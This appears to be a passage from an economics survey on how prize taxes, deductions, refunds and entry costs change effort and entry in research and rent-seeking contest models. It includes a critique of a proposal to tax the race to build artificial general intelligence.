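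With a lower threshold, the tax also reaches the weaker firm. If the government takes half of any prize above 20 million, the stronger firm keeps 60 million and the weaker one keeps 40 million, and total spending falls to 33.3 million. With a threshold of 50 million, the two effects almost cancel out, and total spending is 47.7 million. So in a contest of this kind, a legislature that raised the threshold to protect smaller companies could cause the tax to increase total spending instead of reducing it.

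National borders can have a similar effect. If a country can tax a domestic firm but not its foreign rival, the tax makes the race more even when the domestic firm is ahead and less even when it is behind. Exemptions for universities, state laboratories or young companies work in the same way, making the race more even when the exempt contestant is behind and less even when it is ahead.

These examples assume that each firm knows what the prize is worth to its rival after tax. A firm that underestimated how much the tax had reduced the prize's value to the leader might still stay out, and total spending would then rise by less.

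### Taxes designed to increase effort

Some economists have studied unequal taxes as a way to make contestants work harder. In *Equity and Effectiveness of Optimal Taxation in Contests under an All-Pay Auction* (2012), Mealem and Nitzan consider a designer who wants the highest possible total effort. The designer first changes what each of two contestants would win, and the contestants then choose their efforts. If e₁ and e₂ are the amounts added to the two prizes, with a negative amount for a tax, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances of winning, the designer must satisfy

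p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ = 0

The expected tax from one contestant must therefore pay for the expected subsidy to the other. The designer may have a surplus or a deficit in a single contest, but over a series of identical contests the budget balances on average. The budget excludes the prize, which may be something like a monopoly permit, and the contestants' efforts, which need not be payments to the designer.

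In an all-pay auction, the best scheme makes the two prizes equal. With prizes of 100 million for the stronger firm and 60 million for the weaker one, the designer takes 20 million from the stronger firm's prize and adds 20 million to the weaker firm's. Each firm then competes for 80 million and wins half the time, so the budget balances on average. Total spending is 80 million, compared with 60 million under a 40 percent tax on the stronger firm alone. That tax raises an expected 20 million for the treasury, whereas the designer's scheme uses the revenue it collects to increase the weaker firm's prize.

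The proof is harder when one prize is more than three times the other. In that case, the designer could start from equal prizes and raise both at once. If the stronger firm won more often, a smaller tax on each of its wins could pay for a larger subsidy on each of the weaker firm's wins. Mealem and Nitzan show that the loss of competition would still outweigh the gain from larger prizes.

In a raffle, the best scheme narrows the gap between the two firms' prizes but does not close it. In the same example, the designer takes about 14 million from the stronger firm if it wins and adds about 16 million to the weaker firm's prize. The subsidy can exceed the tax because the stronger firm still wins 53 percent of the time. Equal prizes would raise total spending from 37.5 million to 40 million, and the best scheme raises it to 40.3 million. That is an increase of 7 percent, compared with 67 percent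 in the all-pay auction.

A designer can also bias the rules, for example by counting each dollar the weaker firm spends as more than a dollar. In *Differential Prize Taxation and Structural Discrimination in Contests*, Mealem and Nitzan show that unequal taxes produce more effort than biased rules if the designer of a lottery contest can use only one of the two. In the raffle above, the best biased rules give a total of 40 million, only slightly less than unequal taxes do. Mealem and Nitzan add that taxes are probably easier to introduce, because a legal system may require the rules of a contest to treat everyone equally.

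Using taxes and biased rules together gives an extreme result. In one of Mealem and Nitzan's examples, the prize is worth 100 to one contestant and 2 to the other. The designer taxes away almost all of the first contestant's prize, raises the second's to about 100,000, and biases the rules so heavily that the second wins about once in a thousand contests. Total effort reaches 99.7, nearly all of it from the second contestant. Few firms would spend that much on a one-in-a-thousand chance, even if they trusted the designer to pay. This problem doesn't arise in the model because contestants care only about average profit.

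Other work also questions whether treating contestants equally brings out the most effort. Che and Gale (2003), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, find that a buyer running a contest for an innovation among unequal suppliers should handicap the most efficient one. But Fu and Wu show that the usual advice to level the playing field comes from limited settings and does not hold in general, which is consistent with the difference between the raffle and the all-pay auction.

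### A government that wants less effort

A government that thinks firms are racing too hard has the opposite aim from these designers. It would avoid a tax that makes the contest more even and would not spend the revenue on a larger prize for the weaker firm. A uniform tax is safer because it cuts spending in proportion to the tax rate in both the raffle and the all-pay auction, and the government does not need to know which firm is stronger to impose it.

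Taxing only the weaker firm would cut spending further in the all-pay auction, but it would also favor the stronger firm. At a rate of 40 percent, the stronger firm's expected profit rises from 40 million to 64 million and its chance of winning rises from 70 to 82 percent. Few governments would propose such a tax openly, but exempting a national champion that is already ahead could have the same effect.

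Mealem and Nitzan also consider a designer who may keep a surplus and values it as much as effort. In the all-pay auction, this designer leaves the weaker firm with no prize and the stronger firm with almost none. The weaker firm stays out, the stronger one wins with negligible effort, and the designer collects nearly 100 million. For an existing asset such as a broadcasting licence, this would raise a lot of money and waste almost nothing. It would not work for research, because the prize in the model exists however little the firms spend, whereas a discovery has to be made before anyone can tax it.

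## How the result depends on what the tax allows firms to deduct

A 50 percent tax on the gross prize halves research spending in the two-firm raffle, from 25 million to 12.5 million per firm. A deduction for research costs makes research cheaper. How far this makes up for the smaller prize depends mostly on whether losers can use the deduction.

### When losers get refunds

Under a refundable profit tax, a firm that spends x and wins with probability p expects to earn

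p(1−t)(V−x) − (1−p)(1−t)x = (1−t)(pV−x)

If firms can deduct all their research spending, even when they lose, a tax at rate t multiplies each firm's expected profit by (1−t). The spending that maximizes expected profit without the tax also maximizes it with the tax, so no firm changes its plans. At a 50% rate, the government acts like a partner who pays half the cost of every project and takes half of every prize.

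This argument does not depend on how spending affects the chance of winning, so it holds in the all-pay auction and in Loury's race as well as in the raffle. It also holds if the firms face different rates. In the all-pay auction with one strong and one weak firm, a 40 percent gross tax on the stronger firm raised total spending from 48 million to 60 million. A tax at the same rate with full refunds would leave it at 48 million.

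The firm has to receive the refund when it spends the money, or later with interest. The cost of effort also has to be monetary, since a firm that gains speed by skipping safety tests has no expense to deduct.

### When only the winner can deduct

Under a winner's profit tax, the firm's expected profit is

p(1−t)(V−x) − (1−p)x = p(1−t)V − x + tpx

The first two terms are what the firm would expect under a gross prize tax. The last term is the value of the deduction, which saves the firm tx in tax if it wins. In a raffle with n identical firms, the last dollar just pays for itself when

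(1−t)V(n−1)/(n²x) = 1 − t[1/n + (n−1)/n²]

and solving for x gives

x = (1−t)V(n−1)/(n² − 2tn + t)

With two firms, a prize of 100 million and a 50 percent tax, each firm spends 20 million, compared with 12.5 million under the gross tax and 25 million if losers got refunds. The bracket in the condition shows why. An extra dollar of spending has an even chance of being deductible, which is worth 25 cents. It also makes the firm slightly more likely to win and so to deduct everything else it has spent, which is worth another 12.5 cents. The dollar therefore costs the firm 62.5 cents, compared with a full dollar under the gross tax and 50 cents if losers got refunds.

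Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, solve the two-firm raffle for any case in which the winner and loser bear different costs. Their formula gives the same 20 million. They call a contest in which the winner pays less than the loser a "lazy winner" contest. Their example is weapons procurement, where several companies build prototypes and the government shares the cost with only the company it chooses.

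With five firms, a tax on the winner's profit leaves each firm spending about $9.8 million, much closer to the $8 million under the gross tax than to the untaxed $16 million. Each firm wins one time in five, so it can seldom use the deduction. An extra dollar of spending brings 18 cents of expected tax relief, compared with 37.5 cents when there are two firms. With 20 firms the relief is about 5 cents, and a tax on the winner's profit has almost the same effect as a tax on the prize.

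The difference between the taxes also depends on the rate. Under a gross tax, each ten-point increase in the rate cuts each firm's spending in the two-firm raffle by 2.5 million. Under the winner's profit tax, the first ten points cut it by only 0.7 million, but going from 80 to 90 percent cuts it by 4.8 million. A modest winner's profit tax therefore does little to slow a race between two firms.

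The table shows where the prize of 100 million goes under a 50 percent tax. All amounts are in millions, and revenue is net of refunds.

| Tax base | Firms | Research per firm | Total research | Tax revenue | Profit per firm after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 2 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Refundable profit tax | 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Winner's profit tax | 2 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Gross prize tax | 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 12.5 |
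| No tax | 5 | 16 | 80 | 0 | 4 |
| Refundable profit tax | 5 | 16 | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Winner's profit tax | 5 | 9.8 | 48.8 | 45.1 | 1.2 |
| Gross prize tax | 5 | 8 | 40 | 50 | 2 |

The firms do worse under the winner's profit tax than under the gross tax, even though they pay less tax. With two firms, the deduction saves the winner 10 million in tax but leads the firms to spend a combined 15 million more. If they could lobby together, they would ask the government to abolish the deduction.

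Taxes set at the same rate raise different amounts, so comparing them that way is a little unfair. To collect 40 million from the two-firm raffle, a government could set a gross tax of 40 percent, a winner's profit tax of 50 percent or a refundable tax of 80 percent. Each firm would then spend 15, 20 or 25 million on research and keep a profit of 15, 10 or 5 million, respectively. So for a given revenue, more generous deductions mean more research and lower profits.

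What firms can deduct also affects the discovery date. In the two-firm version of Loury's race with the square-root rule and interest close to zero, a 50 percent gross tax lengthens the average wait from 3.5 years to 5. With a winner's profit tax at the same rate, each firm spends 9.1 million instead of the 12.5 million it would spend untaxed, and the average wait is 4.1 years. A higher interest rate would make the deduction less valuable, since the winner waits years to use it.

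### Taxes that leave profits unchanged

In *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, Glazer and Konrad (1999) study taxes on firms that lobby for a prize. The tax can fall on the firms' realized profits or on their lobbying expenses, and the prize can go to the highest spender or to a firm chosen with probability equal to its share of total spending. They find conditions under which a tax doesn't reduce effort, and conditions under which it raises revenue without lowering the firms' profits.

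The prize equals total research plus tax revenue plus profits, so when the prize and the number of firms are fixed, a tax that raises revenue must reduce research or profits. The refundable profit tax leaves effort unchanged under both of Glazer and Konrad's contest rules. In the raffle, all of its revenue comes out of profits. In an all-pay auction between two equal firms, the firms together spend the whole prize on average, so the tax collects nothing on average.

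Any other tax on these two firms has to draw its revenue from research. Under the winner's profit tax, a firm that spends x breaks even if its chance of winning is

p = x/[(1−t)V + tx]

At a rate of 50 percent, a firm that spends 50 million has to win two thirds of the time to break even, instead of half. Its rival must therefore spend less than that two thirds of the time. Each firm's average spending falls from 50 million to 38.6 million, and the treasury collects the difference, 22.7 million in all. The most a firm will spend is still 100 million, because a firm that spends that much is certain to win, can deduct everything and breaks even, as it did before the tax. Under a gross tax, no firm would spend more than 50 million.

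A tax on spending can raise revenue without lowering profits even in the raffle. If firms must pay a dollar of tax for every dollar they spend on research, each firm cuts its research from 25 million to 12.5 million and pays another 12.5 million in tax. Its total outlay and chance of winning don't change, so its profit stays at 25 million. A 50 percent gross prize tax cuts research by the same amount but also halves the firms' profits. Sela and Minchuk (2021), in *Subsidy and Taxation in All-Pay Auctions under Incomplete Information*, find that a tax or subsidy on the cost of effort also leaves each firm's expected profit unchanged in an all-pay auction where firms don't know each other's prizes.

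The tax raises revenue with almost no loss to the public when firms are lobbying, because it replaces effort that the public did not want. When firms are doing research, the public loses more because the tax also delays the discovery.

### When each firm's prize is private information

So far every firm has known what the discovery is worth to its rivals. Minchuk and Sela (2024), in *Carrots and sticks*, drop this assumption. In their all-pay auction, each contestant knows only its own value of winning, v, and the distribution from which the rivals' values come. Let G(v) be the chance that v is the highest value of all. A contestant with a higher value spends more, so G(v) is also its chance of winning. If costs are proportional to effort and the winner pays a profit tax at rate t, the contestant's effort is

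x(v) = [(1−t)/(1−tG(v))] · [vG(v) − ∫₀ᵛ G(s)ds]

The second bracket is the contestant's effort without a tax. The first bracket is the effect of the tax, which is close to 1−t for a contestant that almost never wins and rises to one for a contestant that always wins.

Suppose two firms have values drawn uniformly between zero and 100 million. Then G(v) is v/100, and untaxed effort is v²/200. The table shows spending in millions at a tax rate of 50 percent.

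| Value of winning | Chance of winning | No tax, or full refunds | Winner's profit tax | Gross prize tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 50% | 12.5 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| 80 | 80% | 32.0 | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

A firm with the highest possible value does not reduce its effort under the winner's profit tax. It is practically certain to win, so it can always deduct its costs, and the tax reduces its costs and its prize in the same proportion. Minchuk and Sela describe two opposing effects. More effort lowers the tax that a winner owes, but it costs more if the contestant loses. The two effects cancel out for a contestant that almost never loses. Effort is strictly unchanged only at the very top of the range, but a firm with a value of 90 million cuts its effort by just 9 percent.

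The tax mostly discourages firms that were unlikely to win. On average, total research in the example falls by 18 percent, from 33.3 million to 27.3 million, while the winner's spending falls by 15 percent, from 25 million to 21.2 million.

Minchuk and Sela judge the tax by how it affects a designer who values the sum of effort and revenue. With proportional costs, a tax on the winner's profit always makes this designer better off. In the example, the total rises from 33.3 million to 50 million, of which 22.7 million is revenue. Refunding the losers' costs raises research back to 33.3 million and cuts revenue to 16.7 million, so the total stays at 50 million. They prove that the refund leaves the total unchanged beyond this example too, even if the refund rate differs from the tax rate. A gross prize tax also gives a total of 50 million in the example, with 16.7 million of research and 33.3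 million of revenue.

The designer's total keeps rising with the tax rate because the prize is independent of effort, as in Mealem and Nitzan's model. For research policy, the effort formula is more useful than this total, because a government that cares when the discovery arrives also cares how much effort firms make.

If each unit of effort costs more than the last, Minchuk and Sela find that refunds increase the designer's total, at least at low tax rates. However, they convert revenue into units of effort in a way that gives the first dollars more weight than later ones. Refunds might not increase the total if revenue were counted in money.

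The model also requires the treasury to learn the winner's true profit after the contest. This is difficult because a company with several projects can charge some of the others' costs to the one that succeeded.

### Established firms and start-ups

Few governments pay a refund to every company that loses money. More often, a company must set the loss against other profits or carry it forward to later years. Katz and Rosenberg (2000), in *Some Implications of Corporate Taxation for Rent-Seeking Activity*, argue that such rules favor established firms over new firms and firms without profits. They find that corporate taxation tends to reduce rent-seeking significantly and can keep new corporations out entirely, leaving the contest to a few profitable, well-established firms. They suggest that the same may be true of patent races.

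In the raffle, an established firm can gain when its rival gets no tax refunds. Suppose an established firm and a start-up compete for a prize of 100 million taxed at 50 percent. The established firm has plenty of other income, so it in effect gets full refunds, while the start-up has no other income and gets none. The established firm spends 24.5 million and the start-up 18.5 million, so the start-up wins 43 percent of the time. After tax, the established firm expects a profit of 16.2 million and the start-up 7 million. If both got refunds, each would expect 12.5 million.

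Against two established firms, the start-up does not compete. The established firms spend 50 million in total, so the start-up's first dollar buys a one in 50 million chance of a prize worth 50 million after tax. On average, that dollar only just earns itself back, and every further dollar returns less. The deduction hardly helps, because a firm that spends so little almost always loses. Without the tax, the start-up would join the race as an equal and expect a profit of 11.1 million. In general, m established firms keep the start-up out of this raffle if the tax rate is at least 1/m, so four are enough at a rate of 25 percent.

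This extreme result depends on the raffle's assumption that a firm's first dollar buys no more of a chance than its millionth. If returns diminish from the start, a small team can do something useful with a small budget, so the start-up would shrink instead of disappearing.

The result also depends on who bears the cost of failed research. Chowdhury and Sheremeta describe a model by Skaperdas and Gan in which entrepreneurs borrow to pay for research and owe nothing if they fail. Two such firms competing for a prize of 100 million spend 33.3 million each. A tax on the winner's profit doesn't change this, because a losing firm bears no cost and so has nothing to deduct. A 50 percent gross tax would still halve their spending.

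Lenders are unlikely to accept those terms for long. Suppose they lend each firm 25 million and ask for 50 million back if it wins, which covers their losses on the firm that fails. If interest is deductible, the winner can deduct the full 50 million, which equals the two firms' combined research spending. As long as lenders set their terms according to each firm's chance of winning, the firms again spend 25 million each, with or without the tax. So a start-up whose backers are paid in deductible interest may be at much less of a disadvantage than one whose founders invested their own savings.

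The disadvantage seems to be small among larger companies. Choi (2025), in *Corporate Tax Asymmetry and Market Power*, finds that the tax penalty differs only modestly between the U.S. listed companies with the lowest and highest markups. The difference arises because the more profitable companies use up their losses sooner. The gap could well be larger for start-ups with a single project, most of which are not listed.

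## How a tax changes who enters the race

A tax can keep a start-up out of the race because its rivals get better tax relief. Even a tax that treats all firms alike can change who competes if firms must pay a fixed cost to enter, such as the cost of a laboratory.

Let each firm pay F to enter a raffle in which the winner keeps (1−t)V. With n identical firms, each expects to earn (1−t)V/n² before paying F, so firms enter until

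n = √((1−t)V/F)

With a prize of 100 million and an entry cost of 4 million, five firms enter and spend 16 million each on research. A 36 percent tax on the gross prize leaves four firms, which spend 12 million each. The firms' total costs, including entry, fall from 100 million to 64 million, and the government collects the other 36 million. The firms expect no profit with or without the tax, so all the revenue comes from money they would otherwise have spent competing.

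The table shows other rates, with amounts in millions.

| Gross prize tax | Firms | Research per firm | Total research | Entry costs | Tax revenue | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 16 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 15 | 60 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 36% | 4 | 12 | 48 | 16 | 36 | 0 |
| 64% | 3 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 64 | 0 |
| 84% | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 84 | 0 |

With a 20 percent tax, the formula gives about 4.5 firms, so four enter and make a small profit. Even a 1 percent tax would drive out the fifth firm, which only just breaks even without it. The other four would then each raise their research from 16 million to 18.6 million and expect a profit of 2.2 million, so a small tax can benefit the firms that remain.

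If the firms are fighting over an existing monopoly right, the tax turns waste into revenue and nobody loses. In a race for a discovery, lower spending also delays the result, which the example leaves out. If hazard rates are proportional to research spending, cutting the total from 80 million to 48 million makes the average wait 67 percent longer. The wait would have been 56 percent longer if all five firms had stayed.

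The example also assumes that firms can deduct nothing. A refundable profit tax that covered entry costs would keep all five firms in the race, because it would shrink every payoff in the same proportion. Firms might instead be able to deduct their research spending, with refunds for losers, but not their entry cost, such as the founders' unpaid time. A 36 percent tax would then still drive out the fifth firm, but the other four would spend 18.75 million each, so total research spending would fall only to 75 million. The government would collect 9 million. An entry fee of 2.25 million per firm would have the same effects.

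Finally, the firms in the example know how many others have entered. Fu, Jiao and Lu (2011) study contests with a random number of entrants in *Contests with Endogenous and Stochastic Entry*. Ghosh and McAfee (2012) have a similar model in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, in which the best entry wins for certain. A firm that enters and makes no further effort wins only if no other firm enters, so in equilibrium the prize times the probability that no other firm enters equals the entry cost. With ten potential firms and the figures above, each firm enters 30 percent of the time, and the chance that none enters is 2.8 percent. A 36 percent tax raises that chance to 4.6 percent, and an 84 percent tax raises it to 21 percent.

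### Too many firms, each too small

In Loury's model, firms enter the race until their expected profit is zero. They pay no separate entry cost, but the returns to research increase at first, which limits how many firms can break even. A firm's efficient scale is the spending x that maximizes h(x)/x, its research speed per dollar.

With a gross prize tax, zero profit means that (1−t)V·h/(r+nh) = x. Combining this with the earlier condition for the most profitable level of spending gives

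x·h′(x)/h(x) = (r+nh)/(r+(n−1)h)

The right side is greater than one, so 1 percent more spending would raise a firm's hazard rate by more than 1 percent. The hazard rate per dollar is still rising, so every firm is below the efficient scale. Firms don't expand, because each can win the prize only once, and some of the extra spending would only win a prize that the firm's existing effort would have won later.

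Suppose a laboratory costs 12 million, a further y million of research spending gives a hazard rate of 0.04√y per year, and the interest rate is close to zero. A firm gets the most speed per dollar by spending another 12 million on research. With a prize of 100 million, five firms enter, spend only 8 million each on research and break even. Four firms spending 12 million each on research would cost 96 million in total, compared with 100 million for the five, and would take about two weeks longer on average, so the loss from small scale is slight in this case. Loury also concluded that more firms enter than is best for society, but that conclusion depends on what the discovery is worth to the public.

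A tax reduces the number of firms without bringing the remaining firms closer to the efficient scale. When the interest rate is near zero, the right side of the condition is n/(n−1), which rises from 1.25 with five firms to 2 with two. So if a tax leaves two firms that just break even, each is further below the efficient scale than the original five were.

This result depends on firms paying for research once, at the start. When they pay yearly, as in Lee and Wilde's model, every firm that can cover its fixed cost spends more per year than the amount that gives the most speed per dollar.

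### What the surviving firms do

How firms pay also determines whether the remaining firms increase their research when rivals leave. The table compares the laboratory example with Doraszelski's example, in which firms pay by the year until somebody wins. Entry costs 12 million in the laboratory example and 10 million in Doraszelski's. In both, five firms enter without a tax and two enter with a 50 percent gross prize tax.

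| | Research per firm, paid once | Average wait | Research per firm per year, paid until somebody wins | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, five firms | 8.0 million | 1.8 years | 9.2 million | 1.0 year |
| 50% tax, if all five stayed | 4.0 million | 2.5 years | 2.3 million | 1.9 years |
| 50% tax, two firms left | 6.3 million | 5.0 years | 1.7 million | 5.7 years |

When firms pay for research once, each survivor has better odds of winning after three rivals leave, so it cuts its research only about half as much as it would have if they had stayed. When firms pay by the year, the survivors cut research further after the rivals leave, because a firm with fewer rivals has less to gain by winning sooner.

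The discovery comes much later in both races because two firms enter instead of five. A forecast that assumed a fixed number of firms would predict a delay of eight or nine months in the first race, but the actual delay is more than three years. That forecast would be reasonable if the tax were announced after the firms had built their laboratories, since they could no longer save the entry cost by leaving.

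Losing rivals may also affect the remaining firms differently. In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 755 software contests that assigned contestants at random. Most contestants did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. If research firms behave similarly, a tax that reduces the number of entrants would lead most of the remaining firms to try harder and the best ones to try less hard.

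### Why sponsors limit entry

People who run research contests often want fewer contestants even when they want more research. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) considers a sponsor who cannot observe how much research firms do or prove in court how good the results are. The sponsor therefore promises a fixed prize for the best innovation. Taylor finds that free entry is not optimal, because each researcher puts in less effort when there are more contestants. In a review of such models, Keller mentions a contest for an efficient refrigerator without chlorofluorocarbons, in which the organizers chose two of 14 contestants, Frigidaire and Whirlpool, to compete for the prize, which Whirlpool won.

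Two is also the best number of firms in several models. In Fu and Lu's *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry* (2006), a sponsor has a fixed budget to divide between the prize and payments to entrants. The sponsor can also charge an entry fee and add the money to the prize. Under the best scheme the firms break even, so total research equals the budget minus the firms' entry costs. Each firm beyond the second adds another entry cost, which reduces total research.

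In a raffle with a budget of 100 million and an entry cost of 4 million per firm, the best scheme charges each of two firms 42 million to enter and offers a prize of 184 million. Together the firms spend 92 million on research, compared with 80 million under free entry. If the entry cost were more than 25 million, a second firm would not enter for a prize of 100 million, and the sponsor would have to subsidize entry instead of charging for it.

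Che and Gale also favor two contestants. For a large class of research contests, their best design is to invite two suppliers to innovate and then let each name the prize it wants.

An entry fee and a prize tax both reduce the number of firms, but only the tax reduces the reward for extra effort once a firm has entered. In the original raffle with a prize of 100 million, suppose the treasury charges each firm a fee of 21 million. Two firms enter and spend 50 million in total on research, and the treasury collects 42 million. Under the 36 percent prize tax, four firms entered and spent 48 million on research, and the treasury collected 36 million. The fee produces more research and more revenue because two fewer firms pay to enter.

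An entry fee that goes to the winner also increases the prize. Ghosh and McAfee assumed that contestants choose both whether to enter and how good their work will be, and found that such a fee can improve the expected quality of the best contribution. Subsidizing entry cannot do this, although it may increase the total contribution.

These results don't carry over directly to patent races. Keller explains that firms in a tournament compete to produce the best innovation by a fixed date, whereas firms in a race compete to be the first to reach a fixed quality. If each firm's hazard rate rises with the square root of its research, several small projects can produce the innovation sooner than two large ones. In the laboratory example, a fee that cut the field from five firms to two would make each firm do more research, but total research would fall from 40 million to 25 million and the average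 wait would nearly double, to 3.5 years.

### When costs are unequal, the weakest firm leaves first

Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, study firms that differ in how much they pay for a unit of effort. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total effort. If m firms take part and firm i pays cᵢ per unit, it expects to earn

(1−t)V·[1 − (m−1)cᵢ/C]² − F

where C is the sum of all the participants' unit costs. (The tax is an addition to their formula.) The expression in brackets is the firm's chance of winning, which is lowest for the firm with the highest cost. That firm earns least and is the first to leave as the tax rises.

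Suppose three firms pay 1, 1.4 and 1.6 per unit of effort and compete for a prize of 100 million. They win 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time and earn an average of 25, 9 and 4 million after paying for effort but before entry costs. If entry costs each firm 3 million, a tax on the prize above 25 percent drives out the weakest firm.

With a 36 percent tax, the strongest firm's earnings before entry costs fall from 25 million to 21.8 million, but the middle firm's rise from 9 million to 11.1 million. The middle firm gains more from the weakest firm's exit than it loses to the tax, so it might well support the tax. Total effort falls by 47 percent, compared with 36 percent if all three firms had stayed.

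Some firms' costs are too high for them to compete even when entry is free. In the example, a third firm would stay out if its cost per unit of effort were more than 2.4. This limit depends only on the other two firms' costs, so a uniform gross tax does not change it. If there is no fixed cost, the tax makes every firm in this contest spend less but drives none of them out.

A less efficient firm can sometimes keep its place in the race by entering before a more efficient one. Fullerton and McAfee show that this is possible only when the difference in efficiency is small. The excluded firm's cost can be at most a third lower than its rivals' when two firms are in the race, and at most about 5 percent lower when there are five. Unequal tax relief can also make an efficient start-up leave before a less efficient company does.

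Choosing the right firms is harder for a sponsor than choosing the right number. Fullerton and McAfee find that a sponsor can obtain a given total effort most cheaply by admitting two firms, as long as the ratio of the last entrant's cost to the average cost does not fall as more firms enter. But an ordinary auction for places, in which all admitted firms pay the same price, picks the most efficient firms only under certain conditions on how costs vary. They therefore propose an auction in which every bidder pays, even those not admitted.

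### A proposal to tax the race for artificial general intelligence

Naudé and Dimitri (2018) apply a contest model to AI in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* and recommend a tax. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can match human intelligence across all kinds of problems. They worry that competing teams may neglect safety to finish first. They cite an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the danger grows with the number of teams, and ask how a government could influence that number.

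They call their model an all-pay contest because losers also bear their costs, but it resembles a raffle that may have no winner. Team i spends xᵢ, its rival spends xⱼ, and team i wins with probability

aᵢxᵢ/(bᵢ + xᵢ + xⱼ)

Here aᵢ is the team's highest possible chance of success, and bᵢ measures how hard the research is. The difficulty has the same effect on the team's chances as a rival that always spends bᵢ.

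Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning, not its profit, but it will not accept an expected loss. If the prize is V and spending is in money, team i can break even only if

xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ aᵢV − bᵢ

Naudé and Dimitri call the right side the team's competition coefficient. The team with the highest coefficient spends an amount equal to its coefficient, and its rivals stay out because they would lose money. If two teams tie for the highest coefficient, they can split the spending in any way.

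Suppose the prize is 100 million and the difficulty is 10 million for both teams. The leading team has a maximum chance of success of 40 percent and its rival 30 percent, so their coefficients are 30 million and 20 million. The leader spends 30 million and succeeds 30 percent of the time, while the rival spends nothing.

A gross prize tax reduces the coefficient to (1−t)aᵢV − bᵢ, so the team takes part only if

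t < 1 − bᵢ/(aᵢV)

At a tax rate of 50 percent, the leader cuts its spending to 10 million and its chance of success falls to 20 percent. At a tax rate of 75 percent, it gives up. Naudé and Dimitri suggest a rate of 1−f, where f is the government's rating of how friendly the AGI is, from zero to one. The winner would keep the whole prize if its AGI was perfectly friendly and none of it if the AGI was as unfriendly as possible.

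They also recommend an intermediate prize for advanced AI that falls short of AGI. A government could offer this prize by buying such systems. If the leader has up to a 60 percent chance of winning an intermediate prize of 25 million, its coefficient rises from 30 million to 45 million, and its chance of building AGI rises from 30 to about 33 percent. Their formula gives 45 percent because it counts the value of the intermediate prize as part of the chance of winning the main one. They expect the extra research to improve the quality of the AGI, but acknowledge that a higher chance of AGI makes public control more urgent.

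The model supports the claim that a gross tax reduces research and makes AGI less likely, but it gives much less support to the rest of the argument. Unless there is a tie, only one team competes before the tax, so the tax can reduce the number of teams only by stopping the research.

A tax can, however, change which team competes. If the rival's difficulty is 2 million instead of 10 million, its coefficient rises to 28 million. The rival still stays out when there is no tax, but if the tax rate is above 20 percent, its coefficient exceeds the leader's and it replaces the leader. At a 50 percent tax, the chance of AGI is then 26 percent instead of 20 percent. We cannot tell from the model whether the new team would be more careful.

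The two recommendations also work against each other. Naudé and Dimitri note that the tax is equivalent to an intermediate prize with a negative value. In the original example, a 50 percent tax lowers the leader's chance of building AGI from 30 to 20 percent, but adding the untaxed intermediate prize raises it back to about 29 percent. They expect taxation and public procurement to raise the amount of research a team needs to compete, but in the model only the intermediate prize does so.

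The tax does reduce the number of teams if the leader maximizes its profit, a case that Naudé and Dimitri consider separately. In the original example, the leader then spends only 7.5 million, which allows the rival to spend 12.5 million. A tax of more than about 56 percent drives the rival out. At that rate, total spending has fallen from 20 million to little more than 3 million, so a government would have to stop most of the research to remove one team.

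The model's largest gap is that teams choose only how much to spend, so a tax on unfriendly AGI cannot make them build a friendlier one. A different model, in which teams also chose how careful to be, would offer a reasonable argument for the tax. A rate of 1−f would then reward them for being careful, provided that the government could judge friendliness correctly and still collect the tax after an unfriendly AGI had appeared.

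The effect of a tax on entry also depends on the tax base. A refundable profit tax would leave every team's break-even point unchanged, so it would not change spending or participation at any rate below 100 percent. Naudé and Dimitri assume that teams can deduct nothing and that a single government can tax every team, though they accept that taxing AI would ultimately require international coordination.

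## Races with several stages, leaders and followers

A tax that is too low to keep a firm out of a race can still make it drop out partway through. Loury's model and the similar ones discussed so far cannot show this, because nothing in them changes until a firm wins. In real research, firms pass milestones, and their rivals often find out. A firm that learns it has fallen behind must decide whether the rest of the race is worth paying for.

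### When a small lead ends the race

In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole begin with two firms that differ only in when they start. Each pays the same amount per year, and its hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on the project. A firm alone in the race would expect a profit, but if both stayed until the discovery, both would expect a loss. The later firm therefore drops out at once, even if it is only a day behind and would have had an almost even chance of winning.

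The proof works backward. If both firms kept going, each would gain experience until it could expect a profit from staying to the end, whatever its rival did. The firm with the head start would reach that point first, and the other, still facing a loss, would quit. Since both firms can foresee this, the trailing firm quits immediately to avoid spending money on a race it would later abandon.

A gross prize tax can create this situation. If the untaxed prize is large enough for two firms to profit, a firm that starts a day late stays in the race. If a tax reduces the prize so that only one firm can profit, the late firm drops out.

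The result depends on the follower having no way to get ahead. If the project has two stages, the follower may finish the first stage early by luck and drive out the former leader, so the follower may have reason to continue for a while. A delay in observing rivals has a similar effect, because a follower can catch up before the leader notices.

Fudenberg and colleagues model the delay with firms that take steps toward a known finish. In each period, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than twice the cost, without seeing what its rival is doing. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits. Firms that are level take two steps at a time when the finish is near. When one firm is a single step behind, both may choose at random how many steps to take.

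Suppose the prize is 100 million, one step costs 8 million and two steps cost 20 million. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the follower takes both steps while the leader takes only one, they tie and each has an even chance of winning the prize. In equilibrium, the leader takes a second step as a precaution 60 percent of the time, and the follower tries to catch up 24 percent of the time.

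With a 50 percent gross tax, these figures become 20 percent and 48 percent. The leader has half as much to lose, so the extra 12 million is worth spending only if a challenge is twice as likely. The firms together spend 20 million on average with or without the tax, but a tie becomes four times as likely. If the tax is above 60 percent, the follower gives up and the leader takes its last step without hurrying.

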